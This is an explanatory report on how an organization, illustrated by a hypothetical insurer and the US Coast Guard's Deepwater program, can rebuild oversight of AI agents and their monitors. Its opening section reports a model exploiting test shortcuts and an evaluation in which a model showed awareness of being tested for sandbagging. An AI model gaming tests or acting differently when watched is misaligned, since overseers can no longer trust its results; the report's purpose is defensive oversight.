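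Next, the officer should check the model version. The risk report covers models that Anthropic had by July 15 and concentrates on two, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. If the insurer uses Opus 5, which Anthropic released after that date, it needs a later assessment. A matching model name isn't always enough either, because evaluators often test pre-release versions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in its last few weeks of development. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, describes a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 (Sol) with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions, so a reader should find out which version produced each result.

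Then the officer should look at how the evaluators reached their result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports name the claim they test and describe the exact system, its tools and safeguards, and how much computation the evaluators allowed. OpenAI has a stake in how others evaluate its models, but its examples show why these details matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes in which the model exploited shortcuts in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours.

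In another example, Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew its alignment was being tested. Someone who read only the score would miss this reason to doubt that the model behaves the same way in ordinary work.

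The officer can then list what the review leaves for the insurer to do.

| The insurer's question | What METR's October review offers | What the insurer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model have hidden aims? | METR thought catastrophe unlikely in July but could not confidently rule out misalignment | Limit the agent's access and practice cutting it off |
| Does the finding apply to the insurer's model? | Only if the report covers that version | Compare the report with the model name in the insurer's log |
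| Does the purchased monitor catch wrongful payments? | Nothing | Run seeded payments through it |
| Does the agent accept a broker's email as proof of cover? | Nothing | Test it with the insurer's own claims |
| Has anyone found new faults since July? | Nothing | Read later reviews and require incident notices in the contract |

### Why the organization still needs its own skill

Someone at the insurer has to know enough to fill in that table. An employee who has never tested a monitor might read that METR agreed the risk was low and conclude that the insurer's payments are safe. A consultant could explain why that doesn't follow, but would need the insurer's staff to say which payments are legitimate.

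The insurer could also hire an evaluator to test its own agents. This might work well for a first set of seeded cases, or for attacks that its staff don't know how to carry out. The insurer should ask for the cases, raw results and scoring rules as well as the report, and have an employee rerun some of the tests. Otherwise it will need the evaluator again after the next model update and depend on two suppliers instead of one.

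The insurer would still have to make its own daily decisions, even with the continuous assessments and quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. If an agent appears to be paying a fraudster at two in the morning, the duty supervisor has to read the log, judge the payment and stop the agent, and no evaluator at the provider's offices will know about it.

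## Rebuilding oversight capacity after it has been lost

An organization that has lost the skill to judge its supplier's work has to rebuild that skill while still using the supplier's product. The US Coast Guard tried this with Deepwater, its largest purchasing program, which it handed to contractors to manage in 2002 and began taking back in 2007. Auditors followed the program throughout, so there is a good record of what the recovery required and which problems remained.

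### How the Coast Guard gave up control

Deepwater was meant to replace or modernize the ships, aircraft and communications equipment that the Coast Guard uses far from shore, at an expected cost of $17 billion. The Coast Guard knew its staff lacked the experience to manage such a large purchase, so it hired a joint venture of two defense companies, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. The Coast Guard described the results it wanted, and the joint venture decided which ships and aircraft would achieve them. The joint venture priced its proposal as a package, and the Coast Guard could not reject any single item.

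Skinner (2007) testified to Congress in *Deepwater* as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the Coast Guard. He said the contractor had full authority over designs, while the Coast Guard's engineers could only give advice, which the contractor could ignore. The Coast Guard had also helped develop 1,175 design standards for its new ships, but it reduced 85% of them to guidance after bidders commented. The contractor could choose its own alternatives and certify that it had met those.

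Joint teams of contractor and government staff were supposed to provide oversight, but the contractor led them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave an early warning in *Contract Management* (2004) that the teams lacked staff, training and the authority to make decisions. After the first year, the Coast Guard gave the contractor a score of 87% and $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus, despite documented problems with schedule, performance and cost. The score left out comments from the specialist who monitored the ships.

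The patrol boats failed first. The Coast Guard planned to lengthen 49 of them from 110 to 123 feet, but the hulls of the first eight began to deform, and some were breached. The Coast Guard withdrew all eight from service in November 2006. The conversions cost about $95 million according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009), or $87 million according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2009).

Meanwhile, a hotline complaint had revealed separate faults on the same boats, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007). The contract required cables that give off little smoke in a fire and outdoor electronics that could withstand extreme weather. The contractor certified that the boats met both requirements when they did not. On one form, it described the weather certification as "not really beneficial". The Coast Guard learned about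 the electronics in July 2005, after it had accepted seven of the eight boats. The inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed the problem if it had read the contractor's forms.

Better-trained staff might have caught those faults, but training would not have saved the National Security Cutter, the fleet's new flagship, because the Coast Guard's engineers found the fault in its design but had no power to stop the work. They warned in December 2002 that the ship's structure was too weak, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the National Security Cutter* (2007). Two independent reviews agreed, and a senior official recommended delaying construction until the contractor fixed the design. The Coast Guard authorized construction in June 2004 anyway. The Navy later confirmed that the ship could not meet the contract's requirement of 230 days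 a year at sea for 30 years.

### Taking the work back

In April 2007, the head of the Coast Guard acknowledged that the Coast Guard had relied too heavily on contractors and announced that it would manage Deepwater itself. Two months later, Skinner warned that taking over before the new staff were in place carried considerable risk, and recommended doing it in phases. The planned reforms would take until fiscal year 2010.

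The Coast Guard took over the main decisions while the contractor finished work already under way. It gave its own engineers authority over technical standards and made its officials the sole leads of the joint teams. In September 2008, it held an open competition for a new patrol boat. The joint venture's contract was due to end in January 2011, almost four years after the announcement.

Hiring was slow, as figures from GAO, GAO's *Coast Guard* (2010) and GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) show.

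| Date | Purchasing posts | Filled | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 855 | 717 | 16% |
| April 2010 | 951 | 761 | 20% |
| November 2010 | 951 | 832 | 13% |

The Coast Guard gained 44 people in the first year, but its vacancy rate rose because its budget had added 100 posts. The vacancy rate alone would have made the effort look like it was failing. Training moved faster, with the number of certified program managers rising from 357 to 601 in little more than a year.

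The program's estimated cost also rose, from $24.2 billion in 2007 to about $28 billion in 2010. Rebuilding oversight probably revealed much of this increase rather than causing it. The 2007 figure was the contractor's forecast of contract costs. When the Coast Guard made its own estimates, it found items missing from that forecast, including $124 million of spare parts for its patrol aircraft. It also found that the contractor had required those aircraft to be ready to fly more often than necessary, which would have raised operating costs. A company that rebuilds its oversight of AI agents should likewise expect reported harm to rise at first, because its reviewers will find mistakes that nobody used to notice.

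Some weaknesses outlasted the takeover. In December 2010, 12 of the Coast Guard's 17 major programs still faced moderate to significant risks in areas such as logistics and technical maturity. GAO's *Offshore Patrol Cutter* (2025) found that the first ship of a later class was more than five years late. A hurricane had badly damaged the shipyard, but the Coast Guard had also let the builder start without a stable design, even though it had regained the power to decide when construction should start. It let a second builder do the same in August 2024. By January 2026, no ship of this class had entered service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Cutter Procurement*.

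### Insourcing and digital teams

The US Defense Department spent nearly $384 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2009, according to GAO. That year, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a plan to replace contractors with up to 30,000 new civil servants over five years. In August 2010, Gates said the change had not saved as much as expected, and froze staff numbers in much of the department. A related effort to rebuild the department's purchasing staff lasted longer, partly because Congress had created a separate fund for it. That staff grew from about 126,000 in 2008 to about 153,000 in 2015, though it missed its targets for contracting and engineering staff. This suggests that a protected budget helps a new team survive, though it doesn't prove that the department made better purchases.

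The UK created the Government Digital Service in 2011 to regain control of government websites and software. The service could block other departments' technology spending, and it built GOV.UK, which replaced hundreds of separate sites. Its director and several senior colleagues left in 2015. Two years later, the National Audit Office found that the service had struggled to redefine its role as it grew.

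In 2014, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for other agencies, set up a digital team called 18F. Agencies paid 18F to build software and to teach their officials how to buy it. In its first few years, the team's fees fell about $32 million short of its costs. GSA called 18F non-critical and closed it in March 2025, dismissing about 90 people, who immediately lost access to their computers and could not hand over their work. Agencies that had only used 18F's engineers lost that help immediately, while those whose officials had learned from the team could keep some of the skill. The US Digital Service, also founded in 2014, had become the US DOGE Service in January 2025, with a different mission.

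The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as a government taskforce, had to build a capacity the government had never had. It began with £100 million and offered some technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay. Within about two years, it had more than 100 technical staff and was testing frontier models before release. Governments can evidently hire such people if they pay enough. But the institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot order them to delay a release.

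### The order of work for AI agents

Suppose the hypothetical insurer had neglected its oversight until none of its staff could check the provider's monitor. It should first recover its logs, then put someone in charge of oversight who has the power to stop agents. Next it should write test cases from past incidents, hire or train reviewers, run seeded tests and renegotiate the contract. It should keep the provider's monitor running throughout. Until the tests are done, it should also limit how much agents can pay without a person's approval.

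The logs come first because the insurer can never recover records that nobody kept. Staff should export whatever the provider still holds and start making their own copy the same day. The owner can also use the logs to see which agents are running, what each can reach, and therefore what a stop order has to cover. If nobody has the authority to order the copy, the insurer has to name the owner first, but in most companies an engineer can start copying logs well before managers agree on an owner.

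The owner should be one named person, with a deputy, who can stop any agent over the objections of the department using it. The owner has to be in place before anyone starts looking for harm. Otherwise the insurer's staff could, like the Coast Guard's engineers, write memos about a fault while the work continues. The owner also has to decide what counts as harm, such as whether an agent may accept a broker's email as proof of cover. Without that decision, staff can't write a test case with a correct answer.

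The test cases come before hiring because they show what the reviewers need to know. If most past incidents were wrongly paid claims, the insurer needs claims specialists more than security engineers. It can also give job candidates a few old logs, without the monitor's scores, and see what they notice. The insurer should hire the team's leader first. A Coast Guard official told GAO that supervisors should be hired before junior staff, who would otherwise have no guidance.

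Reviewers need to be in place before seeded testing begins because someone has to tell real misses from badly written test cases and act on the real ones. If a test shows that the monitor misses a third of wrongful payments, staff will have to check payments by hand until the provider fixes the monitor. A company with no reviewers could do little about the problem except stop the agents.

The insurer negotiates the contract last so that it can use the test results to decide which terms it needs and to bargain for them. The Coast Guard did this in the wrong order. In 2004, GAO warned that the Coast Guard had not begun measuring its contractor against the program's main goals, which it would need to do before deciding on an extension. In May 2006, the Coast Guard granted a 43-month extension, expected to cost more than $3 billion, and less than a year later it announced that it was taking over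 the contractor's role. If the insurer's contract expires before its tests are finished, the insurer should ask for a short extension that includes access to the logs, and negotiate the other terms later.

The insurer could probably finish the first two steps within a few weeks and the whole sequence in six to nine months, with hiring taking the longest. It needs far fewer people than the Coast Guard did.

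### How many people the insurer needs

The insurer's monitor flags 1,000 of its agents' 100,000 tasks each month. The earlier estimate of five minutes per flag is enough time for a supervisor to glance at the score and check that it makes sense. A reviewer who reads the log and writes down a verdict before seeing the score needs ten minutes. The team also needs to prepare, plant and score 60 seeded cases, which takes about an hour per case. It also needs to do 200 blind reviews, in which reviewers spend 15 minutes judging each task without the monitor's help.

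| Work | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tasks | 1,000 × 10 minutes | 167 |
| Seeded cases | 60 × 1 hour | 60 |
| Blind reviews | 200 × 15 minutes | 50 |
| Total | | 277 |

If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, this is 1.7 posts. Leave, illness, training and meetings might reduce the time available for this work to 130 hours, which raises the figure to 2.1. The number of flags makes the biggest difference:

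*hours a month = flags ÷ 6 + 110*

| Flags a month | Share of tasks flagged | Hours | Posts before leave cover | Posts with leave cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 177 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 277 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 443 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 943 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

A manager could save 100 hours a month by raising the monitor's threshold until it flagged only 400 tasks, but the monitor would then miss twice as many harmful tasks, as in the earlier example. The insurer should set the threshold first and then hire enough people to review the flags.

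An update to the monitor could also double the number of flags overnight. A team of three would then be short of time, and the blind reviews would be the easiest work to drop because nobody is waiting for them. The insurer should arrange in advance to borrow claims supervisors if this happens.

These figures don't include nights and weekends. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, or 5.6 posts including cover for leave. With flagged payments on automatic hold, the insurer's claims supervisors can share on-call duty for urgent alerts instead.

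### Keeping reviewers in practice

Two hundred random tasks will rarely contain a serious harm, so reviewers need some known harmful cases among their blind reviews. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The researchers later found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. The insurer could include 20 old incidents in each month's 200 reviews and tell reviewers straight away whether they were right. The experiments used images, so the insurer would need to check that this also works for logs.

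A study of airline pilots suggests that reviewers should spend most of their practice time without the monitor on reconstructing events and reaching a verdict, though they also need to practice the steps for stopping an agent. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next or recognizing a failed instrument. Those who said they kept thinking about the flight while the automation was flying tended to do better.

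Some drills should come as a surprise. In an earlier study, Casner's team gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had trained for. The pilots responded well when an emergency followed the training script, but less reliably when it came unexpectedly. The insurer could tell staff that a drill will happen in the next three months without saying when or which agent it will involve. Someone outside the team has to know about the drill so that it doesn't lead to a real shutdown.

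Drills can also improve results in real emergencies. Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, began regular training for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the injury rate in these births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. They compared the years before and after the training began, so other improvements in care may have contributed. The staff practiced for a specific emergency together, so their training was more like a drill in stopping a runaway agent than a general course on AI safety.

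Rotating reviewers between tasks addresses both fatigue and dependence on one expert. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing before a break from the images. The insurer's reviewers could switch tasks every hour or two and spend one week in four settling claims by hand or writing seeded cases. This would keep them familiar with ordinary claims and teach several people to run the tests.

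### Sharing a team

Small organizations can't justify all this work alone. Suppose ten firms each run 1,000 agent tasks a month and their monitors flag 1% of them. Each firm could review its ten flags in less than two hours, but the seeded cases and blind reviews would take another 110. If the firms share that work, each firm's share is 11 hours. Including the flag reviews, the ten firms need about 127 hours of work a month in total. That is roughly one full-time job, though splitting it between two part-time reviewers would provide cover for absences.

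The Coast Guard also borrowed expertise while rebuilding its own. GAO reports that Navy testers examined the design of its new patrol boat early enough for the builder to correct nearly all the problems they found before a major design review. By 2011, the Coast Guard had about 81 agreements for help, mostly with the military. But only about five were available to program managers, who heard about the others through informal contacts. A pool of firms likewise needs a list of who can do what and how to reach them.

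A shared team can also give every member the same blind spot. If ten firms rely on the same 60 test cases and none involves a refund sent to the wrong client, all ten will be unprepared for that mistake. Each firm should contribute at least six cases from its own history, with customers' details removed. Once a year, someone who hasn't seen the existing cases should write a new set. Each firm must also be able to stop its own agents, because the shared reviewers may be busy with another member's emergency.

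### How rebuilding fails

Rebuilding can fail if contractors fill the new posts. Contractors made up 24% of the Coast Guard's purchasing workforce in April 2010 and 25% that November. Some did work that the Coast Guard considered central, such as engineering and project management. The insurer can hire a consultant to get started, but it should set an end date and pair the consultant with an employee who will take over. It should avoid consultants who also work for the provider, since they might hesitate to criticize the provider's monitor.

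Low pay makes it harder to replace contractors with employees. A UK government review in January 2025 found that departments relied on digital contractors, at about three times the cost of permanent staff, because they could not recruit. Headcount limits can also stop a manager from creating a permanent post even when it would be cheaper. If the insurer can't match the salaries that AI companies pay, it can train its best claims supervisors to read logs and pay them more for the new work.

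A well-paid, fully staffed team will still fail if nobody has to act on what it finds. The Coast Guard's purchasing staff drew up reforms in 2010 to bring their plans into line with the budget. Senior officials in another department called these "noble endeavors", but said nobody outside the purchasing department was responsible for carrying them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs*. The insurer can avoid this by making the head of claims answer for how quickly the department fixes problems the reviewers report. If the head of claims wants to restart an agent that the reviewers stopped, someone outside the claims department should decide and record the reasons.
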